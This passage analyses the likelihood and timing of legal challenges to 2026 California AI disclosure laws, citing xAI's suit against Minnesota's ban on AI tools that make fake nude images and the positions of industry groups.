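Four of the 2026 disclosure laws start on January 1, 2027, and companies often sue just before a law takes effect, as xAI did over AB 2013. Waiting that long can hurt a company's request for an emergency order. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* describes xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. xAI asked for an emergency order three days before the ban took effect, and the judge refused, partly because a company facing immediate harm would have acted sooner.

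Despite the delay, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the ban about a month after the judge's final refusal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The case offers little guidance on whether California's disclosure laws are valid, because Minnesota banned a tool outright, while California mostly requires companies to provide information.

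Some likely challengers also have less reason to sue. No group, not even TechNet, had registered opposition to SB 1000 when an Assembly committee considered it in June. The advertising industry opposed SB 1050 until the end, so it has more reason to sue. Platforms may prefer to wait for the Ninth Circuit's decision on AB 2013, which could greatly strengthen their case against AB 2713 or show that a First Amendment challenge is not worth bringing.
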